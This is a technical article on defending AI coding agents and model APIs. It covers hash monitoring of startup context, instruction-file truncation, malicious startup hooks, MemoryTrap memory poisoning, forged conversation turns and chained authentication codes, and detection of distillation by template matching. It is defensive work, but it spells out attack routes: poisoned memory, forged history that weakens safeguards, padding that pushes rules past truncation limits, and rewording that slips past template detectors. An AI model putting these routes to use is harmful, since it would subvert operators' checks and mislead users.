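| Part of the startup context | Tokens yesterday | Tokens today | Hash | Approved change | Result |
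|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | 3,000 | 3,000 | same | not needed | no alert |
| Tool descriptions | 1,200 | 1,650 | different | new plug-in | no alert |
| Startup file | 900 | 900 | different | none found | alert |
| Recalled memory | 400 | 400 | same | not needed | no alert |
| Total | 5,500 | 5,950 | | | |

The total token count rises by 8%, all of it from the approved plug-in. The unapproved edit adds no tokens and shows up only in the hash.

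The number of false alarms depends mainly on how well the operator can match changes to approvals. Developers edit instruction files, switch between versions of a project and install updates, all of which can change the hashes of startup files. Suppose 200 developers each start ten sessions a day in the same project, and a colleague edits its AGENTS.md. A monitor that compares each session with the old hash raises 2,000 alerts a day until someone updates the record. If it groups alerts by the new hash, it raises only one, and it could avoid that one too by checking the project's review system for an approval.

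Personal files rarely have a review history, so the operator may have to ask the owner about an edit. A reviewer can also approve an ordinary-looking file without noticing a harmful line far down in it.

### Missing instructions in a larger context

A monitor can also reveal that instructions have gone missing. In autogent's *We Found a Regression in Our Own AI Agent*, the agent's monitor took a second measurement 16 days after the first and found that the startup context had grown by 24%, from 12,956 to 16,126 tokens. Part of the increase was deliberate, because the agent now had 29 tools instead of 11. The instructions had also grown by 14%, which was less expected.

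More importantly, a separate field showed that the harness had truncated two files, because it delivered at most 20,000 characters per file. PLAYBOOK.md had 39,673 characters and CONTEXT.md had 41,739, so the model received only about half of each. New rules went at the end of these files, so the model was missing the most recent ones.

The percentage of a file's characters that reach the model is a better measure of truncation than the total size or the file's delivered size. It was 50% for PLAYBOOK.md and 48% for CONTEXT.md. An alert for a shrinking total would have missed this because the total had risen. A truncated file's delivered size stays at 20,000 characters however much anyone adds to the file.

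Missing text can matter for security as much as added text. If one of the lost rules had told the agent to ask before deleting files, the agent would have become more dangerous without anyone adding a harmful instruction. An attacker could also push later rules past the limit by inserting harmless text near the top of a long file.

To fix the problem, autogent raised the limit to 60,000 characters per file. Because the files had kept growing, the fix would increase the delivered instructions from 57,733 to 118,373 characters (105%). The monitor gives its most serious alert for any increase above 10%, so the fix would trigger that alert and look far worse than the original fault.

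Ordinary growth would also trigger that alert. autogent estimated that the system prompt grew by about 500 tokens a week. At that rate it would grow by 10% in about two and a half weeks, rather than the six to eight autogent expected, so every monthly comparison would produce an alert. Bob's monitor instead sets a limit for each section of the startup text, with a warning at 20 KB and an alert at 30 KB. These limits are just as arbitrary, but they show which section grew.

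OpenClaw used to mark a file as truncated only if it exceeded the 20,000-character limit per file. Three files of 10,000 characters each were below that limit but together exceeded the total limit, which was then 24,000, so the third was cut without being marked. A code change by gumadeiras fixed this by comparing each file's original length with its delivered length. OpenClaw now also tells the model that some files are incomplete and that it should read them directly, while the file names and sizes go to the operator's logs.

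Some decreases are harmless. The startup context gets smaller when an operator turns on tool search, and OpenClaw has a setting that leaves out the startup files when a conversation continues. Sub-agents also start with less text than the main agent. An operator should therefore match decreases, like increases, to approved changes.

### Code that runs before the first prompt

Monitoring the context covers only text that reaches the model, but opening a project can also start programs. Coding agents ask users whether they trust a project before working in it. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) reports that once a user agrees, code from the repository can run before the user types anything. In Codex, the project's configuration named a local tool server, which the agent started automatically. In Claude Code, project settings made one of the agent's routine startup commands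 run a program from the repository. Neither case required the model to respond or the user to approve a command.

Datadog cites three malicious packages from npm, a public collection of JavaScript code, that added start-of-session commands to Claude Code. These commands ran whenever someone reopened an affected project.

Codex has a defence much like the hash monitor. It hashes the definition of each hook, a command that runs at a set point such as the start of a session. Codex skips the hook until the user has reviewed that exact definition, so any change to it requires a new review. But the hash doesn't cover scripts that the definition refers to, so somebody could rewrite a script without triggering another review. The method Datadog found in Codex didn't use a hook, so this defence didn't apply to it.

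The list of monitored files should therefore include configuration files and the scripts they name. Code that runs at startup might still change these files, or the monitor's records, before the monitor compares them. Keeping the records outside the repository and checking a new project before anyone trusts it would reduce this risk.

Datadog also recommends watching for agents that start Git, Python, Node.js or a command shell from inside the project, especially before the first prompt. This also happens in legitimate projects, so Datadog advises combining several details, such as which program started the process, where the file is and when it ran. Its main advice is to open unfamiliar repositories in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. Datadog has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software that monitors coding agents, but it describes its tests in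 enough detail for others to repeat them.

### MemoryTrap

An attack can also use startup files to affect later sessions. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco researcher Idan Habler discusses MemoryTrap, a method Cisco disclosed for compromising Claude Code's memory. The attacker's text reached persistent memory and other places that the agent treated as trusted instructions, so it could influence the agent's later behavior. Habler says the flaw has been fixed but doesn't explain how.

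He warns that a single poisoned memory can spread to other sessions, users and sub-agents. In Claude Code, how far it spreads probably depends on which file it is in. The model's own notes stay on one machine, where all sessions in the same repository share them. A team shares the project's CLAUDE.md through version control, so harmful text there could reach every colleague who downloads the latest version.

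A hash check would detect a change to either file, but it is much more useful for CLAUDE.md, because the agent routinely updates its memory files as it works. For memory files, the operator needs to know what caused each entry to change. Habler recommends tracking where memories come from, giving them expiry dates, requiring explicit authorization, and keeping system instructions separate from text that users control.

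### Why text before the first message is a weak signal

Harnesses often put text that the user didn't type before the user's first message. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, and Codex does much the same with the instructions it gathers. A rule that flags any such message would flag every session with a CLAUDE.md. If all sessions have one, the rule's precision is no higher than the prevalence of real anomalies.

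Some harmless notices appear only occasionally, so a detector that looks only for unusual text can flag them by mistake. OpenClaw adds a marker if a startup file is missing and a notice if it has truncated one. After certain resets, it also adds up to 2,800 characters of recent daily notes, but only for the first turn. In a Claude Code sub-agent, the main model writes even the first prompt, so a person may not have written any of the text.

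Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, encountered this problem while trying to detect something other than attacks. Nautilus Compass is a plug-in for Claude Code that looks for "persona drift", in which an agent gradually forgets the user's rules or repeats mistakes. It compares each prompt with 25 example sentences about good working habits and 35 about mistakes. A language model converts the sentences into lists of numbers, so the plug-in can calculate how similar they are in meaning:

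drift score = average similarity to the 3 closest good examples − average similarity to the 3 closest bad examples

These averages weight some examples more heavily than others. The plug-in raises an alert if the score falls below −0.032 or if the prompt is very similar to any one bad example.

Many of the false alerts came from task notifications, monitor output and reminders, which Claude Code passed to the plug-in through the same channel as the user's prompts. These messages often contained technical words such as "timeout" and "size", which made them resemble the bad examples. Wang added a filter that recognizes common markers in these messages and skips the drift calculation for them. Wang estimates that this reduced false alerts by 80% in the project's own session traces, but gives no counts, and other deployments may see a very different reduction.

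Such a filter helps only if it keeps the true alerts, which is harder to ensure when the aim is to detect attacks. The filter recognizes harness messages by markers in the text, so an attacker who copies a marker into a prompt injection could make the detector skip it. It would be safer for the harness to record the source of each piece of text it adds to the context, and for the detector to rely on that record. The record could also help expose forged earlier turns.

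## Checking whether earlier conversation turns are real

A forged turn is text included in a request as an earlier part of the conversation, although the user or the model never wrote it. Many services cannot recognise forged turns because they keep no copy of the conversation and rely on the history sent with each request.

*Architecting Conversational Data Systems for Stateless LLM APIs* (2026) gives two reasons for the stateless design: providers can handle more traffic by adding servers, and they can keep customers separate. In 287 coding sessions analysed in *Pull* (2026), repeated text turned 280 million tokens of original content into 5.56 billion billed tokens, about 20 times as many.

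The first request a server receives can already contain ten turns. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves, and gives an example. A provider that allows this can't treat a developer's invented history as an attack.

The risk is greater when the public can write the conversation history. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, studied 17 plug-ins that add chatbots to websites. Eight of them, used by about 8,000 sites, let the visitor's browser send some or all of the history and don't check it. Fabricated history can weaken a model's safeguards, and in these tests it made attacks three to eight times as successful. Fewer than 8,000 sites are probably exposed, since only 125 of 200 sites in a spot check had a working chatbot. The developers of the most popular plug-in also made critical fixes after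 the researchers contacted them.

The safest design is for a website to accept only the new message from the browser and take everything else from the server's own records. If the history has to come from the client, the server can check the history's role order, session identifier or text, or an authentication code attached to each turn.

### Role order, session identifiers and stored copies

A message's role is usually user, assistant or system. Anthropic trains its models on alternating user and assistant turns, so an unusual order may be worth examining. Its newer models also accept system messages during a conversation. According to AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages*, such a message must follow either a user message or an assistant message that ends with a server tool result, and it must either be last or come just before an assistant turn. The server rejects requests that break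 these rules.

If the last message in the list has the assistant role, the developer has written the beginning of the model's answer, which Anthropic calls a prefill. Anthropic accepts prefills for Claude 4.5 and earlier models but returns an error for all others, so a sudden rise in these errors after a model upgrade is more likely to come from old code than from an attack.

The rules also differ between providers. caliban-ai's *ADR 0008 · Role::System messages are positional (leading-only)* (2026), a design note from an open-source project, reports that OpenAI's interface accepts system messages anywhere in the list, while Google's Gemini takes the system prompt in a separate field. A monitor that covers several providers needs separate rules for each.

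A forged history in the usual order passes all of these checks. A visitor's browser has no reason to send system messages, so a website's server can reject them even if the model provider would accept them.

A server can also check whether it has a record of the session. If it never issued the identifier in a request, it has no evidence that the earlier turns in that request took place. This check produces false alarms when sessions expire. Anthropic is testing message threads, in which the server keeps the conversation for a short time and the client sends only new messages with the identifier of the previous response. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. The client then gets an error and has to resend the whole conversation to open a new thread, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic prueba hilos de mensajes para acelerar agentes de larga duración*. A user who returns after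 a ten-minute phone call would therefore appear to start a new session with a long history. This could happen often, because Anthropic has turned threads on for most Claude Code users.

A known identifier doesn't prove that the text is genuine either. To check the text, the server can compare the returned history with its own copy, or with a hash of that copy. A hash takes less space, but the software has to write out the conversation in exactly the same format each time.

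Besides using storage, keeping a full copy can create legal problems. *Architecting Conversational Data Systems for Stateless LLM APIs* points out that organisations lose control over sensitive conversations when a model provider stores them, which can make it harder to comply with regional data laws. Authentication codes let a server check the history without storing its text.

### Chaining a code to each turn

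A keyed authentication code is a short value that software computes from a text and a secret key. Anyone can compute an ordinary hash, but only someone with the key can produce a valid code. The server computes one for each turn when it first processes that turn, and includes the code of the turn before:

code for turn n = MAC(key; session identifier, n, role, text of turn n, code for turn n − 1)

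MAC stands for "message authentication code". The first turn has no predecessor, so its code uses a fixed starting value. The client stores the codes with the conversation and sends both back with the next request.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks why invoice 1182 is too high, the agent answers that the supplier charged 40 euros too much, and the bookkeeper requests a refund. The agent waits for approval, and the client then sends all three turns back. Somebody has changed "40" to "400" in the agent's answer. The server recomputes the codes in order, using each recomputed code to calculate the next one. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones:

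| Turn | Original code | Recomputed code | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: question about the invoice | 7c1e | 7c1e | yes |
| 2: agent's answer, altered | a90b | 3d86 | no |
| 3: refund request | 52f4 | e017 | no |

The refund request is unchanged, but its code no longer matches because that code is calculated partly from the code for turn 2. The earliest mismatch shows where the alteration begins. With ordinary hashes, the attacker could have recalculated the values for turns 2 and 3 and returned a history that looked consistent.

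Including the session identifier and turn number in each turn's code prevents somebody from moving a genuine turn to another conversation or position, but they can still cut off the end of the conversation. If the client returns only the first turn, that turn's code is still valid, so the server would also need to store the latest code for each session.

That creates a problem when a user asks for a second answer to the same question, because the conversation then has two genuine branches. *VCT* (2026) proposes a system for verifiable transcripts that combines the branches of a conversation, and then all of an account's conversations, into a single record that the user and the server both confirm. If a user wants to share only some turns, the system puts them in a new chain and both parties sign its end. The recipient can then check the excerpt without trusting the server's display of it.

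A valid code proves only that the server processed the text in that session. If the model gave a wrong answer, or an attacker typed a false claim as an ordinary user message, the server would give that text a valid code too.

### A comparison of eight kinds of defence

Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, compared eight families of defence in 3,249 test sessions with Gemini, GLM and GPT models. Three check the integrity of stored history using a hash, signed changes or a ledger. Four are older prompt-injection defences, which the researchers treat as pattern-based filters. The eighth uses "gates" to try to stop instructions meant to override the model's existing ones.

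Most sessions had 15 turns. The first four established a correct answer to a simple question, such as what 1 + 1 is. At the fifth turn, the test software introduced a false claim by changing the stored history, adding material from an invented source, or giving the model an instruction. The remaining turns showed whether the model accepted the claim.

The paper's coverage theorem says that what a defence can detect depends on where the attacker makes the change:

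- A hash check detects any change to stored history, but it can't detect false material that arrives in a new document or message.
- A provenance check detects outside material whose record is missing or wrong, but not material from a trusted source that an attacker has taken over.
- Neither check can detect an override instruction in the current message. The researchers argue, less formally, that no outside filter can catch all of these without also flagging some legitimate instructions.

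The theorem also does not rule out an attack that splits a false claim into pieces that each look harmless. Every check passes, but the pieces together mislead the model.

Much of the theorem follows from its definitions, as the researchers acknowledge. The comparison of defences is more informative:

| Defence | Altered histories detected | Override instructions detected | Clean sessions flagged |
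|---|---|---|---|
| Hash, signature and ledger checks | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Four older prompt-injection defences | 10% | 100% | 35–50% |
| Gate that refuses anything resembling an override | not tested | 100% | 40% |
| Two gates based on the source of an instruction | not tested | 100% | 0% |

The older defences gave so many false alarms because they reacted to phrases such as "peer-reviewed", which also occur in ordinary conversation. The 35–50% range is imprecise because each defence was tested on only 20 clean sessions. For the defence that flagged 45% of them, the 95% confidence interval is 26% to 66%.

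The 10% detection rate also isn't directly comparable with the false-alarm rate, because it counts only flags at the turn where the attack occurred, while a clean session counts as flagged if any turn triggers an alert. The paper also reports flags at any turn for the altered histories. Counted that way, the four defences flagged 71 of 240 sessions with altered history (30%) and 33 of 80 clean sessions (41%), so an alert from one of them was no evidence that anyone had changed the history.

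### How far the results apply

Giovanny and colleagues tested gates based on provenance only on override instructions, so their results don't show that the gates detect altered history in general, as the paper's summary might suggest. Each gate raised no false alarms in 40 harmless sessions, half of which contained legitimate instructions that resembled overrides, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7.5%. The gates also depended heavily on wording. When the researchers rephrased the attacks, the model accepted the false claim in about 48% to 50% of turns with the gates and 49% without them.

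The hash check caught all 126 altered sessions with each of two models and raised no alarms in 600 sessions with unaltered history. Testing a second model adds little evidence, because the check doesn't use the model's output. The 600 sessions also don't show how the check would perform in ordinary use, since the paper doesn't describe any of them as containing an honest edit.

A hash check detects any change to the stored text but can't show whether the new text is true. In the arithmetic example from one of the two scripts for altering history, the replacement answer is correct, and the false claim comes in the user's next question. The check still raises an alert because the stored answer has changed.

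The check also failed when the attacker could rewrite the stored hash, detecting nothing in 20 such sessions. A keyed code should prevent this if the attacker can't reach the key, but an attacker who takes over the software that issues the codes could still produce valid ones.

Detecting altered history made only a modest difference to the models' answers, partly because the attacks rarely worked even without the check. With one script, Gemini accepted the false claim in 0.1% of turns without the check and 0.0% with it, while GLM's rate went from 2.5% to 2.7%. With the other script, Gemini's rate fell from 3.6% to 0.4% and GLM's from 5.6% to 4.7%. The benefit could be larger for other models or for attacks aimed at something more harmful than a false belief about arithmetic.

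The researchers had hoped to keep the median delay below 5%, but measured 11.6% with Gemini and 13.8% (about 3.3 seconds per turn) with GLM. Computing a hash takes microseconds, so most of this delay probably had another cause, perhaps varying response times at the model providers.

An attack can succeed even when the conversation history is valid. The attacks made from several harmless-looking pieces passed every check in all 120 sessions. One of the two types never persuaded the models, but the other led them to accept the false claim in 18% to 34% of turns, depending on the model and the number of pieces.

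The same three independent researchers wrote the test software, most of the attacks and their own versions of the defences, so the results need replication by others. They set their main criteria in advance and released their code. They also tested small numbers of attacks using material from other projects, but ran them in their own software. In one of these tests, a provenance check reduced successful attacks with a set of poisoned documents from seven in ten to none.

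### Honest changes that fail the checks

Anthropic already runs a check that gives a better idea of how often legitimate software changes conversation history. Some Claude models return their reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the client sends back with the rest of the conversation. According to Anthropic's developer guide *preserved thinking*, each block has a signature tied to the system prompt, the tools and all earlier messages. If any of these has changed, the server rejects the request or, if the developer prefers, drops the affected blocks and continues.

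Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help article on the same check, says the check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on several other models. Anthropic introduced the check to make it harder to train other models on Claude's reasoning without permission. It can't authenticate every conversation history, because a conversation without thinking blocks has no signatures.

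Anthropic acknowledges that changing earlier turns has legitimate uses, and its guide lists many ordinary changes that make the check fail. Some harnesses put the current time in the system prompt, so the prompt changes with every request. Others add a short reminder after each tool result and remove it before the next call. Adding a tool during a session can also invalidate the signatures, and so can using an image URL that returns a new screenshot each time.

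The check also fails in long conversations when a harness replaces old turns with a summary but keeps recent ones, because the recent thinking blocks no longer match the text before them. Anthropic avoids this if its own server writes the summary, because the check then uses the conversation as the client sent it. An operator that uses chained codes could do something similar by having the server write the summary and start a new chain from it.

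People also edit conversations deliberately. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) argues that chat programs should let users revise earlier turns, because their intentions change and old text can get in the way. An edit breaks the chain if the program keeps the later turns, because every code from the edit onwards then fails. If the program instead discards everything after the edited question and asks the model again, the remaining codes are still valid.

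| Honest cause | What fails | Record that could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Example dialogue written by a developer | the example turns have no codes or server copy | hash of the approved examples |
| Regenerated answer | comparison with the latest version, though the codes are valid | list of the conversation's branches |
| Edited turn with later turns kept | all codes from the edit onwards | log of the user's edit |
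| Chat imported from another service | identifier, server copy and codes | label marking the turns as imported |
| Summary in place of old turns | server copy and codes | summary written and coded by the server |

Faults in the service can also make genuine conversations fail. On 23 January 2026, conversations with Claude failed with invalid-signature errors when developers mixed traffic between Anthropic's own service, Amazon's and Google's. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) advised developers to keep the platforms separate until the company had a fix. Even after the fix, responses from the affected period could still cause errors if developers sent them to a different platform.

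Honest changes to earlier turns are probably much more common than forged turns, so even a check that makes no technical errors has a base-rate problem. If 3,000 of 100,000 sessions contained an honest change and 10 contained a forged turn, only about 0.3% of the alarms would be for forged turns, and an analyst would have to find out who made each change and why.

An operator can reduce this work by treating a failed check as a sign that some turns are unverified and deciding what the agent may do with them. For example, if the bookkeeper imports an old chat, the agent could use it to answer questions about the invoice but ask for the amount and bank account again before paying a refund.

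## Repeated prompt templates: Anthropic's account of coordinated extraction

An operator can check startup files and conversation history one session at a time, but has to compare many sessions to find a repeated template. The best-known public example comes from a dispute about distillation, training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but object when a competitor distils their models without permission.

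In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, and it says labs get around this through proxy services that resell access.

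### The three campaigns

The campaigns differed greatly in size:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions | request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
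| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents, tool use | request metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic reports identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing only for DeepSeek, whose campaign was the smallest of the three, with less than 1% of the exchanges. It suspects that DeepSeek spread requests over many accounts to get more of them through and avoid detection. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation. It is uncertain how much template matching helped to find the two larger campaigns.

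Anthropic gives an approximate version of one prompt template, in which the user addresses Claude as an expert data analyst and asks for insights based on real data, with complete reasoning. Any consultancy might write such a prompt. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Spreading the prompts across many accounts makes each account look ordinary. If 30,000 copies came from 300 accounts, each account would have sent only about 100. Across all three campaigns, accounts averaged about 690 exchanges each over a period that Anthropic doesn't state. If every model call counts as an exchange, a developer with a busy coding agent could reach that number within days.

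Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many legitimate customers also switch on release day, so the move is weak evidence of extraction without the metadata and infrastructure evidence.

### What outsiders can confirm

Anthropic published no error rates for its detectors. It doesn't report how many honest accounts they flagged, how many campaigns they missed, or how many ordinary customers send equally repetitive prompts, so outsiders can't calculate the detectors' precision. The published evidence consists of totals, one approximate prompt and a general description of how Anthropic identified the companies, in some cases with help from unnamed industry partners. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and cites the campaigns to support export controls on chips.

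OpenAI provides some support for Anthropic's account. Just Security reports that in the same month, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek, but it was describing its own service.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the models and skills they believe the companies copied, but don't describe their evidence. They date DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.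 Their figure of "millions of exchanges" covers several American companies, so it can't confirm Anthropic's total.

Public denials seem to have come mainly from Chinese officials. According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, China's commerce ministry denied the September accusations and said the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models". In July, the US government had separately claimed that Moonshot used Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Moonshot had not commented on that claim when The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* appeared. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers outside Moonshot pointed to a lack of evidence for the Kimi K3 claim. Their objection doesn't directly bear on the February campaigns.

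### Larger campaigns later in 2026

In February, Google also reported a distillation attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. This was slightly smaller than the DeepSeek campaign. By April, the White House was accusing China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Anthropic's own numbers then rose sharply. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, covers seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them. The periods differ, so the last column of this table divides each total by the number of days:

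| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic had by then counted 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. If both totals are complete, at least 122 million exchanges followed between 6 June and the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. That is plausible, because Anthropic puts the busiest day at nearly 3 million. Anthropic may also have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba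 after June.

Alibaba's campaign should have been a good target for template matching, because its software added the same fixed prompt to every request. Moonshot's traffic, by contrast, included almost 300,000 requests from its own customers, which it forwarded to Claude over ten days without telling the customers. These requests had no common purpose, and Moonshot spread them over 5,380 accounts, so each account sent fewer than six a day on average, compared with about 850 on Alibaba's busiest day.

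### How template matching works

Andrei Broder developed the standard method in the 1990s to find near-identical web pages. Anthropic hasn't published its own method, so the steps below show one that an operator could use, which may differ from Anthropic's.

The software first normalises each prompt by converting it to lower case, removing punctuation and replacing details such as numbers and e-mail addresses with placeholders. For example, "Check invoice 1182" and "check invoice 1190" both become "check invoice NUMBER".

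It then cuts the text into overlapping sequences of, say, three words. Take this normalised prompt:

> check invoice NUMBER for the customer and explain any difference in the total

The prompt has 13 words, which give 11 three-word sequences, starting with "check invoice NUMBER" and "invoice NUMBER for". If a second prompt has "supplier" in place of "customer", the two prompts still share the eight sequences that don't include that word.

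The Jaccard similarity of two prompts is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The two invoice prompts share 8 of 14 sequences, so their similarity is 0.57. A single changed word lowers the similarity much less in a longer text. In a 300-word prompt, the similarity would still be 0.98.

Comparing every pair of prompts takes too long, because a million prompts form about 500 billion pairs. The software first reduces each prompt to a short signature with a technique called MinHash. MinHash hashes every word sequence in a prompt to a random-looking number and keeps only the smallest. Across two prompts, the smallest number is equally likely to come from any of their distinct sequences. The prompts get the same smallest number when it comes from a sequence they share, so the probability of a match equals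 their Jaccard similarity.

A single comparison would give a very rough estimate, so the software repeats it with 100 different hash functions. If 80 of the 100 numbers agree, the estimated similarity is 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.04.

Comparing all pairs of signatures would still be slow. The software therefore divides each signature into b bands of r numbers and looks for prompts that agree on a whole band, which it can do by sorting. With a similarity of s, all r numbers in one band agree with probability s^r. The probability that at least one band agrees is:

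P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Suppose the 100 numbers form 20 bands of five. At a similarity of 0.8, one band agrees with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33. The probability that all 20 bands disagree is 0.67^20, or about 0.0004, so the software finds 99.96% of such pairs. For other similarities the results are:

| Similarity | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 5% | 19% | 47% | 80% | 97% | 99.96% |

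If only 1% of the 500 billion pairs had a similarity of 0.3, the bands would select about 5% of those, or roughly 240 million pairs. The software should therefore calculate the exact similarity of the selected pairs and discard those below a chosen limit.

A more serious weakness of whole-prompt comparison is that it can miss a short template filled with long material. Anthropic's example prompt has about 35 words. If an account attaches a different 500-word table to each copy, two such prompts share only 33 of 1,033 sequences, a similarity of 0.03. The bands will almost certainly miss them, even though the instructions are identical.

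An operator can avoid this by comparing the instructions separately from the data, which is easy if they arrive in different parts of the request. For a known template, the operator can instead measure the share of its sequences that appear in the prompt. That share would be 100% here, however long the table was.

### Why honest customers repeat themselves

Most software built on a language model adds the same text to every request. Suppose a support product adds 900 words of instructions to each customer's e-mail of about 100 words. Any two of its prompts would have a similarity of about 0.8, even if the e-mails had nothing in common, so template matching would put nearly all of the product's traffic into one group.

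Coding agents also repeat prompt templates across unrelated customers. In the sample Claude Code session described earlier, the first call contained 7,895 tokens, including the user's first message, and 4,200 of them were the system prompt. If two users had only the system prompt in common, their first calls would have a similarity of roughly 0.36, and the bands would pair them about 12% of the time. An operator should remove text that comes from known harnesses before comparing the rest.

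Developers also reuse prompt text to save money. Model providers often charge less for the beginning of a prompt if they have recently processed the same text, so developers try to keep that part identical across requests.

Moonshot has published a measurement of this repetition in *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024), which describes the system that runs its Kimi chatbot. The system saves processed text in blocks of 512 tokens and reuses them when a later prompt begins the same way. In a sample of real traffic, more than half of the blocks were never reused, but some were used tens of thousands of times. The most used blocks probably contained standard instructions. Any search for text that arrives tens of thousands of times would also find blocks like these.

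Evaluations repeat prompts by design. A research group that runs 1,000 test questions ten times on each of three models sends 30,000 prompts that share a template and test one skill. Batch jobs also reuse a template, for example when an insurer has a model sort a year's claims. Since distillation is probably rare compared with these uses, most large groups of matching prompts will be harmless.

### Links between accounts

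Repeated text is more suspicious when it connects accounts presented as unrelated. The research group sends its 30,000 prompts from its own account, pays for them under its own name, and has little reason to divide them among hundreds of accounts with different owners. Repetition alone barely changes the odds that a customer is distilling, because it is common among honest customers too. A hidden connection between hundreds of accounts is stronger evidence because it should be much rarer among honest customers.

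The US agencies concentrate on such account and usage signals. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the ones they recommend watching. The table combines some of these with the signs Anthropic described in February and adds an honest cause for each:

| Signal | Honest cause |
|---|---|
| Use around the clock with no idle periods | batch jobs, automated support |
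| New subscription that quickly reaches its limit | a company moving an existing product to the service |
| Sudden change in identifying metadata | a software update or a new office network |
| Several accounts with one payment method | a university department or an agency |
| Requests that start together | scheduled jobs |
| Many requests for one narrow skill | an evaluation or a single-purpose product |

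Requiring several signals at once removes many false alarms, but some honest groups would still match. For example, 200 students on a data analysis course might all use their lecturer's prompt on accounts the university pays for, and most might start the evening before the deadline. Their traffic would share a template, a payment method, a time and a narrow purpose. An operator could clear them by checking who opened the accounts, but that check has to be reliable. Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened verification for all three.

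Account links can also expose abuse when the prompts look innocent. Anthropic describes an app company that used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, about 4,700 invented people exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and nothing in a single exchange revealed that the users believed they were talking to humans. Most of the accounts belonged to proxy networks based in China, and Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often catch such accounts.

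Anthropic attributed the February campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. A repeated template can help find coordinated accounts, but it isn't enough to identify who is behind them, because two companies may use the same public prompt and one proxy service may work for several companies. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

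Customers may not notice when a provider wrongly suspects them of distillation. Help Net Security reports that the agencies advise providers to alter their answers to suspected distillers or send their requests to weaker models, without telling them. A research group under mistaken suspicion could therefore publish test results that don't reflect the model it meant to test. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but a provider can only do this if it knows who they are. When the evidence is uncertain, a gentler response is to ask the customer to verify their identity, as Anthropic sometimes does.

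### Rewording and mixed traffic

Small changes in wording quickly weaken template matching. If two long prompts differ in every tenth word, three of every ten three-word sequences change and the similarity falls to 0.54. The bands find about 60% of these pairs. If every fifth word differs, the similarity is 0.25 and the bands find only 2%. A language model can easily produce this much variation without changing the meaning.

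Lowering the similarity limit would catch more reworded prompts, but also more unrelated ones. Comparing prompts by meaning usually handles rewording better. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation and then groups the summaries by topic. It helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were using similar prompts to write search-engine spam, although no single conversation had broken the usage policy. Grouping by meaning also causes false alarms, because thousands of unrelated people ask for help with the same kinds of spreadsheet.

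*JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had combined both kinds of comparison a few months earlier. The tool helps researchers find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. It shows conversations in groups and compares individual prompts with 666 known jailbreaks, by meaning and by shared words. The analyst first filters for conversations with harmful content to keep the number manageable. That filter would remove most distillation traffic, since an answer to a coding question isn't harmful.

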